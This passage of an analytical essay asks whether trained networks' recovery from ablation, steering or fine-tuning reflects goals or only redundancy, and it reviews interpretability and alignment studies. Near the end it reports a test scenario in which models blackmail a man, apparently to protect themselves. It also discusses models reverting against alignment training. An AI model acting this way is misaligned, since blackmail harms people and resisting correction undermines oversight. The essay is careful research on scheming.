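In the second example, ablation does less and less damage because the component's net contribution has already shrunk before anyone removes it. On the usual graphs, this would look like growing resistance. Researchers could detect the shrinkage by recording what the later component contributes in the intact network at each checkpoint. They could not rely on a list of counterweight heads from another model, because a head's role can differ between models. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppressing heads, which oppose the right answer in GPT-2 small, help with the task in Pythia, because there they mainly lower the score of "John".

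Normalization could also raise the compensated fraction. In the formula given earlier, an ablation that shortens the residual stream scales up the token's whole remaining logit. Suppose a head's direct effect stays at 0.5 and removing the head always raises the scale by 2%, but the token's logit grows from 5 to 10 during training. Removing the head leaves 4.5 at the first checkpoint and 9.5 at the second, so the rescaling adds back 0.09 and 0.19. The compensated fraction rises from 18% to 38%.

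| Example | Checkpoint | Direct effect | Fall after ablation | Compensation | Compensated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything grows | Early | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Everything grows | Late | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Stronger counterweight | Early | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Stronger counterweight | Late | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Larger logit, same rescaling | Early | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
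| Larger logit, same rescaling | Late | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 38% |

### Relearning after an ablation

Networks recover far more completely when experimenters train them further after removing part of the network. During this relearning, gradient descent changes the remaining weights, whereas compensation happens in a single forward pass.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained several small language models to recognize names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, this cut the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. After two more passes through the training data, the score had recovered to 0.915.

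As the network recovered, neurons in earlier layers took over much of the representation of place names, which had mostly been in later layers. These neurons had often responded to related concepts before the damage, and many still did afterward. Lo and colleagues call this capacity "neuroplasticity", a term from brain science. The network reached almost the same performance with a different internal organization, which makes the result a tempting example of goal pursuit.

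The training loss is enough to explain the recovery. During retraining, the researchers again gave the network labeled examples and penalized it when it missed names. Gradient descent used those errors to adjust whichever neurons could reduce them, and neurons that already responded to something similar needed less adjustment. The objective came from the researchers' training procedure, so the recovery could have happened even if the damaged network did not represent that objective or contain any record of what it had lost.

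A comparison with random damage gives even less reason to assume a special drive to restore place names. When Lo and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2, the F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219. With retraining, it rose to 0.330 after two passes and 0.453 after eight, slightly above its original value. The network recovered from both kinds of removal, but recovery was slower after the random one, and the concept ended up distributed differently across the layers. The random removal had also done more damage, so the slower recovery is not clear evidence that networks preferentially restore important concepts.

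### Reversion after fine-tuning

A related claim is that language models "resist" attempts to change their behavior after pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies alignment training, which uses a relatively small set of examples to make a model's answers safer or more helpful. It reports that models trained this way tend to return to their pretrained behavior when they are fine-tuned further. It calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound.

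To test resistance, they fine-tuned a model in stages and saved a copy after each one. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward) and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in every comparison. For one Llama 2 model, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, while for a Llama 3 model on the same data the losses were much closer, at 0.254 and 0.257. However, the two directions use different target texts, and the earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict. If so, part of the gap would not come from the model's tendency to return to its old behavior.

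Ji and colleagues describe rebound as a return to an earlier state. To test for it, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as favorable film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive examples were more positive at first, but they became negative faster and ended up more negative. The initial drop in positivity was also steeper in larger models. In TinyLlama, a small open model that they tested after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the drop became steeper with more pretraining.

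Their explanation relies on the amount of data. A language model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a model with limited capacity does best overall by compressing the largest body of text well. Ji and colleagues derive a relation that they compare to springs in a row:

F ∝ |D_i| × Δ_i

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ_i is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset when further training disturbs the model. F corresponds to the force, which is the same for every spring in the row. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance should change the model's distance from the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its distance from the pretraining data. The derivation simplifies by treating the model as compressing all the data together, although alignment training comes after pretraining.

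On this account, reversion needs no goal of keeping the old behavior, any more than a stretched spring needs one to return to its resting length. The rebound experiment is even easier to explain because the second round of training explicitly rewarded negative text, so only the speed of the change needs further explanation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples, proposing that reversion comes mainly from those whose targets differ most from the aligned model's predictions. Those examples also produce the largest gradients, so this version too attributes reversion to the training data and the loss.

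Recovery of a behavior that the current training loss penalizes would be harder to explain this way. Neither set of experiments tested for this, because Lo and colleagues rewarded the lost skill during retraining, and Ji and colleagues rewarded the opposite of what they had just taught.

### Longer training can make a network more fragile

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to disrupt by changing its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after the same kind of instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before the tuning. One might expect the opposite if networks acquired a goal during training and became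 better at protecting it.

Those checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate, the size of the training steps, was falling. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and reduced the learning rate to zero in each. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. With enough noise, a longer-trained model ended up worse overall than one trained for less time.

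They explain this with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Let σ_n be the strength of the *n*th feature, *d* the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

Learning a new feature improves the intact network's predictions, but noise can disrupt that feature. If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 0.5 can lower the noisy network's loss by up to 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.01. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so further training eventually raises the noisy network's loss.

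This result does not show that compensation falls during training, because weight noise affects every component, including any backups, while an ablation removes one component and leaves the rest intact. A network with two routes to an answer could still produce it after losing either one, but fail when noise degrades both. It could become more redundant and more sensitive to noise over the same period. Springer and colleagues left pruning, the form of damage closest to ablation, to future work. They also saw no harm from longer pretraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens under the same tuning, though they suspect that growing sensitivity is universal.

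Training length may not be the main influence on compensation. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) measures how much performance models lose when their weights are stored at lower precision. In models with 160 million parameters, the peak learning rate and the shape of its schedule affected this loss more than the number of training tokens did. In a 7-billion-parameter model, higher learning rates led to smaller losses even when the models predicted text equally well at full precision. A graph of compensation against training time could confound training length with learning rate, because the learning rate usually falls as training proceeds.

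## What would the pursuit of a goal predict that redundancy does not?

Positing a goal helps explain recovery after an ablation only if it predicts something that spare routes, normalization and standing opposition do not. Philosophers and engineers took up a similar problem in the 1940s, when thermostats and heat-seeking missiles made it natural to speak of goals in things without minds. They asked what a missile closing in on its target has in common with a falcon chasing its prey. Their answers suggest criteria for trained networks, although philosophers still disagree about what meeting them would prove.

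### The same end by different means

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wrote about equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting points and by different means, but he did not treat it as evidence of a purpose. For example, half of an early sea urchin embryo can still grow into a complete larva. Von Bertalanffy denied that this proves a vital force guides growth, as some biologists had claimed, because an open system, one that exchanges matter with its surroundings, can settle into a steady state that doesn't depend on where it started.

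In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed negative feedback as a mechanism for purposeful behavior. In negative feedback, a system's output changes its surroundings, and the system senses the change and adjusts its output. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) defined adaptation partly by what a system would have done in other circumstances. Ernest Nagel (1961) described goal-directed systems as "directively organized" and later used the body's regulation of its water as an example.

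Tugby (2024) reviews this tradition in *The property of goal-directedness* and sums up its shared idea as two properties. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It is persistent if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course under some range of disturbances. A falcon has both properties, since it can find prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves. Neither definition mentions goals, because these philosophers wanted to explain goal-directedness in terms of ordinary causes.

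On this definition, a disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome if the system didn't compensate. It can come from inside or outside the system, so a network that compensates for a lost head can count as persistent. But if the outcome is that "Mary" outscores "John", removing a head that supplies a tenth of the margin is not a disturbance, because "Mary" would still be ahead without compensation. Few of the measurements described so far meet this standard. Gupta and colleagues' result for GPT-2 XL does, because compensation kept the right name ahead on average.

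### A ball in a bowl

Critics object that things without goals can also have plasticity and persistence. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if someone pushes it back up, it rolls down again, but few people would say it has the goal of reaching the bottom. Physics offers many similar cases. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel himself pointed out that one can state classical mechanics in the language of purposes, using laws under which a body takes the path that minimizes some quantity.

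Nagel answered the objection by asking whether the disturbance and the response could have been unrelated. The ball's position in the bowl determines the force with which gravity pulls it back. But the amount of water in the blood and the activity of the kidneys could occur in many combinations, and one follows the other only because of how the body is built. This test excludes the ball but not the backup heads in GPT-2 small, since training could have given those heads weights that ignored the Name Movers. It also seems to exclude compensation from normalization, where the formula for the last step determines the response whatever the network has learned.

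Another reply is that a system pursuing a goal can often reach it by different means, whereas the ball can only roll downhill, so a low wall across the bowl stops it. Alex Flint builds on this contrast in *The ground of optimization*, an essay on AI alignment. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not such a system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

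Flint accepts that a ball in a valley weakly meets the definition. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a wall. On this view, the ball and the robot are at different points on a continuous scale.

A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent is also an optimizing system. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the later steps bring it back to about 1.414. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, since a negative guess leads to −1.414 instead, but few programs would recover from such interference at all.

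The essay's most useful idea for the question of goals is what Flint calls retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it carry the ball somewhere else just as reliably. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of its valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all of its cells.

The definition remains a proposal. *Defining optimization*, a page on research into the foundations of agency, notes that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. Dovetail, a group that works on such definitions, distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about a change. This matches most people's intuition but doesn't explain how an experimenter would recognize that a system is trying.

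### Finding out what a system controls

Perceptual control theory, a branch of psychology that began around 1960, has a more practical answer. Its central claim is that living things act to keep their perceptions near an internal standard. *Control blindness* gives the example of a person in a shower who turns the hot tap until the water feels right. The temperature they feel is the controlled variable, and the temperature they want is the reference.

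Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe such a loop with four equations:

p = K_i × Q_i

e = r − p

Q_o = K_o × e

Q_i = K_f × Q_o + K_d × D

Here *p* is the perception, *r* the reference and *e* the error between them. Q_i is the quantity that the system senses, Q_o is its output, and *D* is a disturbance from outside. Each *K* is a constant that determines how strongly one thing affects the next. Solving for the perception gives

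p = [G / (1 + G)] × r + [K_i × K_d / (1 + G)] × D

where G = K_i × K_o × K_f is the loop gain. The feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + G. If an open window would cool an unregulated room by 10 degrees, a heating system with a gain of 9 lets the temperature fall by only 1 degree. If K_f is zero, the output has no effect on the sensed quantity, G is zero too, and the disturbance has its full effect.

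This is the basis of the test for the controlled variable, in which an experimenter guesses which quantity a system controls, disturbs that quantity, and compares the result with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The guess was probably right if the quantity moves much less than expected because the system's own action cancels the disturbance. If it moves as far as expected, the system isn't controlling it.

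In a demonstration by Powers and colleagues, a ball on a computer screen changes in position, shape and orientation, each under a separate random disturbance. A participant secretly chooses one of these to hold steady, using a mouse that affects all three equally. The computer almost always identifies the right one. The mouse movements correlate best with the two aspects the participant is ignoring. The chosen aspect barely changes because the mouse cancels its disturbance, while the same movements change the other two.

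This test detects the right thing, but many simple systems pass it. *Living Control Systems* applies the theory to the knee jerk, in which a tap on the tendon stretches a muscle and the muscle contracts to resist the stretch. A reflex can therefore count as control, although it has nothing like the separate, flexible goal a schemer would need.

An ablation study resembles the test, since the experimenter disturbs a score and checks how much of the disturbance reaches the output. A network that compensates for 90% of the disturbance cancels as much as a feedback loop with a gain of 9 would. But a system can cancel a disturbance without any feedback about the result. A heater that responds only to an outdoor thermometer could, with the right settings, offset 90% of the effect of a cold night. It would not respond if someone left the refrigerator open, because it doesn't measure the temperature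 of the room.

Backup heads and counterweights seem to work like the outdoor thermometer. They respond to what earlier components wrote, or to its absence, and receive no report of the final score. Another equation in Powers and colleagues' account suggests how to tell the two kinds of heater apart:

K_f × ΔQ_o = −K_d × ΔD

A high-gain control system changes its output by whatever amount cancels the disturbance. If someone blocks half of a radiator, which halves K_f, the system must produce about twice as much heat to offset the same cold night. The heater with the outdoor thermometer would produce the same heat as before and leave the room colder.

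### Criteria for goal-level compensation

These accounts suggest that recovery would have to meet three conditions before a goal explained it better than redundancy does. Together, these conditions define goal-level compensation.

If a system is pursuing a goal, its compensation should depend on information about the outcome. It should try something else because the first attempt failed, and it should stop compensating if an experimenter hides the failure from it. Redundancy does not predict this dependence, because a spare route can supply the missing contribution whether or not anything checks the result.

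A system that can work out how to reach a goal should also sometimes recover by new means, provided that some remain available. Redundancy predicts recovery only where a spare route already exists. In a network with fixed weights, a means is new if the intact network did not use it for this outcome and training did not rehearse it as a substitute. A network trained with dropout has had to manage with parts missing many times, so its recovery from such losses is weak evidence of a goal.

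Finally, if the goal changes, the recovery should serve the new goal. If a damaged robot still reaches the kitchen, and an experimenter then changes its stored destination to the bedroom, the robot should reach the bedroom despite the same damage. A spare route that leads only to the kitchen would not get it there.

This last criterion is easy to satisfy by accident. The Mary experiments used many different names, and the backup heads restored whichever name was right in each sentence. The target changed from name to name because the sentence changed, and any network that reads its input will give different answers to different sentences. The experimenter has to change the goal while leaving the rest of the situation alone. Even then, two fixed routes that both read the same stored target would follow the change together, so the criterion is convincing only in combination with new means.

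| System | Responds to the outcome | Finds new means | Recovery follows a changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No, there is no separate goal to change |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, if someone turns the dial |
| Backup heads in GPT-2 small | No | No, they also copy names in ordinary text | No known goal to change, though they follow the sentence |
| Flint's robot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone edits its memory |

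A thermostat responds to the outcome and is easy to retarget, but it has only one way of warming a room. Those two properties therefore don't show that a system can find another way to reach a goal, as a person might by lighting a fire or putting on a coat when the heating is broken.

### One forward pass and many

The Mary experiments could not have met the first criterion, because they examined a single forward pass. Each head acts only once at each position in the text, and the final scores do not exist until every layer has finished, so a head cannot adjust its output based on how that output affected the score of "Mary".

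Later layers can still correct earlier ones. In principle, one layer could compute a candidate answer, the next could evaluate it, and a third could revise it. Such a network would be responding to its own estimate of the outcome, but only as many times as its layers allow. In GPT-2 small, the three Name Movers are in the tenth and eleventh of 12 layers, so at most two later layers of heads can respond to their ablation. That is enough for a fixed correction but leaves very little room for a search.

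*The ground of optimization* classifies a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system. The network turns an image into an answer and stops, so if someone changes the answer afterward, nothing inside the network will change it back.

When a model generates text or acts in an environment, however, its output affects its later input, which closes the loop that the equations for control require. Each token it generates becomes part of the input to the next pass, so it can write a wrong step in a calculation and then correct it. A model that uses tools may receive an error message and run a different command. The weights are still fixed and the ablated component is still missing, but the model now receives information about its failure and can act again.

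A closed loop makes goal-level compensation possible but does not show that it occurred. The error message may have no effect on the model's output, or the remaining heads may supply the right answer on every pass without using feedback. An experimenter would have to show that the recovery depends on information about the outcome.

*The ground of optimization* treats a computer running gradient descent as an optimizing system, and by the same reasoning a network together with its training procedure is one too. The relearning that Lo and colleagues observed is therefore a real case of reaching the same end by different means, but the system that reached it includes the training procedure as well as the network.

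### A goal in one place should be fragile

Even if a network has a goal, it is unclear whether that should make it more or less robust to ablation. *The ground of optimization* observes that systems with a distinct part that does the optimizing may cope well with changes to the world but badly with changes to that part. For example, a robot that carries a ball to the lowest point can deal with walls and a misplaced ball. But cutting a wire or altering one bit of its code may disable it, and reversing a sign may make it carry the ball to the highest point.

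The same should hold for a network that stores its goal in one place. The network may recover from the ablation of one means to the goal by using another, but ablating the goal itself should end or redirect the pursuit, because nothing is left to specify the old outcome. A goal copied into many places would be more robust, as the tree's DNA is, but this would be another case of redundancy, because the robustness would come from the copies.

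| What the experimenter ablates | If one component stores the goal | If many components store copies of it | If there are spare routes and no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One means to the outcome | Recovery, possibly by a new means | Recovery, possibly by a new means | Recovery where a spare route exists |
| One component that stores the goal | The pursuit stops or changes direction | Little change | No such component exists |

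Widespread self-repair is hard to use as support for goal realism. The idea of a distinct internal goal best fits Carlsmith's clean goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from the skills that serve it. But clean goal-directedness predicts at least one component whose loss the network can't easily make up for. A network that recovers from every ablation looks more like his messy kind, or like a redundant network without a goal.

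A defender of the argument could reply that an agent has a reason to protect its goal, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. This is plausible for an agent that can act over time, for instance by keeping notes on what it is doing. It doesn't explain recovery within one forward pass, where the network has no opportunity to act between the damage and the answer. If the protection was already in the weights, training must have put it there, and the defender would need to explain why training rewarded it.

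Someone could therefore cite robustness as a sign of a well-protected goal and fragility as a sign of a localized one, but an ablation can't test for a goal if both results count as evidence of one. Either prediction is reasonable if the experimenter makes it in advance and says which components should be fragile.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

Philosophers have met this difficulty in another form. The simplest version of the plasticity and persistence account has trouble with systems that have a goal but never reach it. The usual remedy is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. On this view, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse if it would chase and catch one that appeared.

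Tugby argues that this remedy runs into the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. One kind involves a "fink", something that removes a property just when someone tests for it. In the original example, a wire is live, but a device cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches it. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting to catch one.

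Ablating the component that stores a goal is a fink in this sense. It removes the goal, so a failure to recover doesn't show that the network never had it. For dispositions, the philosopher David Lewis proposed requiring that the object keep the relevant internal properties throughout the test. The equivalent for a network is to ablate only the means and leave the goal intact. This is good advice, but it requires knowing beforehand which component stores the goal.

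Other counterexamples involve "antidotes" and "mimickers". An antidote blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place, as boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. A robot that has lost its wheels may likewise still store its destination but be unable to get there. A mimicker produces the expected effect without the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but, when struck, makes a noise so irritating that a bystander tears it apart. Spare routes mimic goal pursuit because they restore an outcome whether or not anything in the network represents it.

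Saying that the system would reach its goal unless some obstacle prevented it does little to exclude such cases, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents success makes the statement trivially true. Tugby doesn't claim that a satisfactory definition is impossible, but he suggests that goal-directedness is a real property of certain complex systems, a kind of power that explains why they would behave as they do in various circumstances. A power can be present even if nothing ever triggers it, so a system's failure to reach its goal is no longer puzzling.

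Tugby's realism is broader than the goal realism that Belrose and Pope criticized. It doesn't require a separate component or an explicit representation, and he notes that most or even all powers might count as goal-directed if only a little plasticity and persistence is required. Someone could therefore accept Tugby's realism and still doubt that language models contain the kind of goal that scheming requires.

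### The reductionist reply

A reductionist can accept all three criteria and still deny that they reveal anything beyond behavior and its causes. Most of the philosophers who developed the idea of plasticity and persistence were reductionists. If a damaged robot finds a new route to a new destination, they would say its stored destination is one of many causes of its movements.

No ablation is likely to settle that disagreement, since both sides would predict the same movements. But the experiment would still bear on the part that matters for AI risk, which is whether training produces a goal separate from the behavior it rewards. Belrose and Pope doubted that it would. A stored target would be evidence against their view, whatever we called it, if it could change on its own and then lead the system to the new target by unfamiliar means.

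Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more basic objection that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher has modeled the agent and its goals. A common behavioral method measures how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is maximizing some quantity. In their example, a mouse in a maze may or may not want cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as searching. The method excludes goals the system can't affect, but they reply that what counts as affecting a goal also depends on the researcher's model.

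They also ask what the goal is supposed to be. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. With a second mouse, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal arrangements. Some of what defines a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They cite research suggesting that mouse brains track progress through a task and need not represent the goal explicitly. If trained networks work this way, an experimenter looking for a single component that stores the goal might find nothing to ablate.

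As evidence, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. This result supports a narrower claim than the one they draw from it. Two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, for example because their hidden neurons are in a different order, so it's hard to tell from raw weights what a network computes. Sorting points into two groups also isn't pursuing an outcome in Nagel's or Flint's sense. So the experiment doesn't show that a researcher would fail to find a target in the activations of a network that navigates a maze.

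Their objection about the choice of goal is harder to answer. In the Mary case, a compensated fraction can't show whether the goal is to predict "Mary" or to predict whichever name appears once. The test for the controlled variable partly answers the objection, because an experimenter can look for situations in which the candidate goals require different actions. This would rule out some goals but still leave more than one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. Instead of asking how goal-directed a system is overall, an experimenter can also test whether changing one particular representation changes where the damaged system ends up.

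## Has any trained system been seen to recover in the way a goal would predict?

Some trained systems recover from interference in ways that meet one or two of the three criteria for goal-level compensation, but none of the experiments below shows a trained network meeting all three. To judge each case, we need to know whether the system had feedback about the outcome, whether it recovered by new means, and whether its recovery would have followed a changed goal. The last is usually the hardest to determine, because researchers rarely damage a system and change its goal in the same experiment.

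### A damaged robot with a known objective

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that has an undisputed objective and finds a new way to walk after damage to its legs. Before the damage, a search program uses a simulation of the intact robot to collect thousands of gaits and predict how fast each one will be. The damaged robot then tries a promising gait, measures its speed, and updates its predictions for similar gaits. It usually takes less than two minutes to find a gait that works well, and it doesn't need to work out which leg is broken.

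This recovery depends on feedback, because the robot needs speed measurements to distinguish good gaits from bad ones. If engineers replaced speed with another measure, the same search would look for gaits that score well on that measure instead. The gait the robot ends up using is only partly new. The robot may never have walked with it before, but it resembles gaits already in the robot's collection.

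The robot therefore relies on redundancy as well as an objective. It stores several gaits and uses its measured speed to choose between them. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also provide redundancy, but the network doesn't measure the result to select them. The robot's recovery can't show that training gives a network a goal, because engineers programmed its objective.

### A language model that repairs a copy of itself

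A language model can receive its objective as an instruction. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to damaged copies of their own weights. For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, they damaged the copy by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise. This copy solved none of 200 math test problems. After the model edited it, the copy solved 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made edits that left their copies at 0%.

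The model that made the repair ran on its intact weights throughout the session, and only the copy contained the noise. The researchers told the model that some values in the copy were corrupt, but not which ones. They asked it to find and repair the damage, and said they would compare the edited copy with the damaged one on new problems. This was deliberate repair on instruction rather than compensation, since the damaged copy solved nothing until the intact model changed the copy's weights.

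The session is still a clear example of recovery guided by feedback. The model could write code, inspect the copy's activations, and run the copy with and without an edit on the same problems. It first looked for the fault in the earliest layers, but dropped its edits there when they failed its tests. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the median, and found one in layer 30 that was 1,397 times as large. Limiting the weights in that layer and one other to five times the median made the copy worse. The model then limited the weights in 20 matrices to 15 times the median. In its final test, the copy with this edit solved 26.7% of the problems, while the unedited copy still solved none.

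Fan and colleagues gave the model no repair procedure, so it had to choose its own method. It also didn't restore the lost values, since the new weights in the damaged rows were uncorrelated with the originals. But the model may have needed only to shrink the noise in those rows to a level that the rest of the copy's network could already tolerate. The limit left that noise at roughly ten times the normal spread of the matrix's weights. In the researchers' earlier test on 24 easy problems, noise of 20 or even 60 times the normal spread barely affected accuracy.

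Most of its edits were unnecessary. When the researchers applied only the change to the matrix in layer 30, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems, close to the intact model's score. The changes to the other 19 matrices did not repair the copy by themselves and apparently made the full repair less effective.

The model's edits changed with its task. In other sessions, the researchers asked it to improve its own undamaged weights. It often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer, so it compared its activations in finished and unfinished answers and slightly weakened the difference in one layer. Nobody gave it a different goal for the same damaged copy, such as restoring one skill and leaving another broken. Success at that would mainly show that the model can follow instructions, whereas scheming would require a goal that persists when the model is told to do something else.

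The difference between model sizes is also hard to attribute to goals. Each size had only one repair session. In the 2-billion-parameter model's session, 99% of the code runs produced errors. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models tested their edits but submitted ones that had scored 0%. These failures suggest that the smaller models lacked the skill to debug a network, whatever their goals were.

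### Returning to the question under steering

Language models sometimes recover without being told to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary tasks, such as organizing a closet, while pushing them toward an unrelated topic. They did this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream at every token the model generates. They took the vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large number of directions, many of which correspond to recognizable topics.

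In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a real explanation of probability. Another language model, acting as judge, gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering still had some effect, because the second attempt included a stray reference to a law of optics.

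Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and in 3.8% of all steered answers it restarted and improved. The smaller Llama and Gemma models did so in less than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues saw no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers, so steering caused the restarts. They caution that they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training, because they tested only five models from two families. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed any answer that drifted back to the question without one.

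Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so it does not need to detect the steering of its activations. The researchers gave the same model, without steering, the opening of an off-topic answer as if it had already written it. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on matching prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

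This is still feedback about the outcome, because the model's own text shows that the answer has gone wrong. But nobody hid the off-topic text from a steered model to see whether the restarts stopped, so the test doesn't show that the restarts depend on that text.

The researchers then asked why the model stayed on topic after a restart, although the steering continued. Perhaps any relevant text would have helped it do so. They compared three conditions in 447 cases where Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved:

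| What the steered model had to work with | Average relevance of the text that followed |
|---|---|
| No opening text | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the correction, from internal mechanisms that the correction activates, or both.

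However, the comparison may favor the restarts. In all 447 cases, the restart had already improved the answer, but the researchers did not select the continuations in the other two conditions for success. Some of the difference could therefore come from this selection. A fairer comparison would include the restarts that failed.

The researchers found 26 directions in the sparse autoencoder whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random directions with similar activity did not lower it. The 26 directions therefore seem to contribute to the restarts, but most restarts occurred without them.

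It is less clear what these directions represent. About half of them were no more active on shuffled answers than on matching ones, so they can't all detect off-topic text. On 20 new prompts, ablating the whole set lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers in each condition, the difference is only three answers. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to have found a distinct monitoring circuit.

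Restarting an answer is probably not a new means, because people often correct themselves in writing and a language model can learn from those examples, even if nobody trained it specifically to recover from steering. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of answers that go off topic and then recover. The model then restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that helped stayed about the same. So a model can learn the pattern of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself.

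Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a similar effect. The restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and about half of the restarts still improved the answer. When the model recovered, it also returned to whichever question the researchers had asked, but this may show only that it uses its prompt, as with the names in the Mary task. The researchers didn't change the question partway through an answer to see whether the restart would follow the new one.

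### Reasoning that returns after someone removes it

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Researchers can delete a sentence from it, let the model continue, and see whether the same idea comes back. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using a test scenario where models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to protect themselves. Some of the reasoning that leads to these threats mentions the model's own survival.

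They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. At each sentence, they generated 100 alternative continuations. If the content of a removed sentence came back later, they intervened again at that point. The number of interventions needed before the content stayed away is what they call the sentence's resilience. They then measured how much the final decision changed when the content was completely absent:

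importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | content of S never returns) ‖ p(A)]

Here *p(A)* is the distribution of final actions with the sentence present, and *p(A′)* is the distribution with the sentence's content removed. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same.

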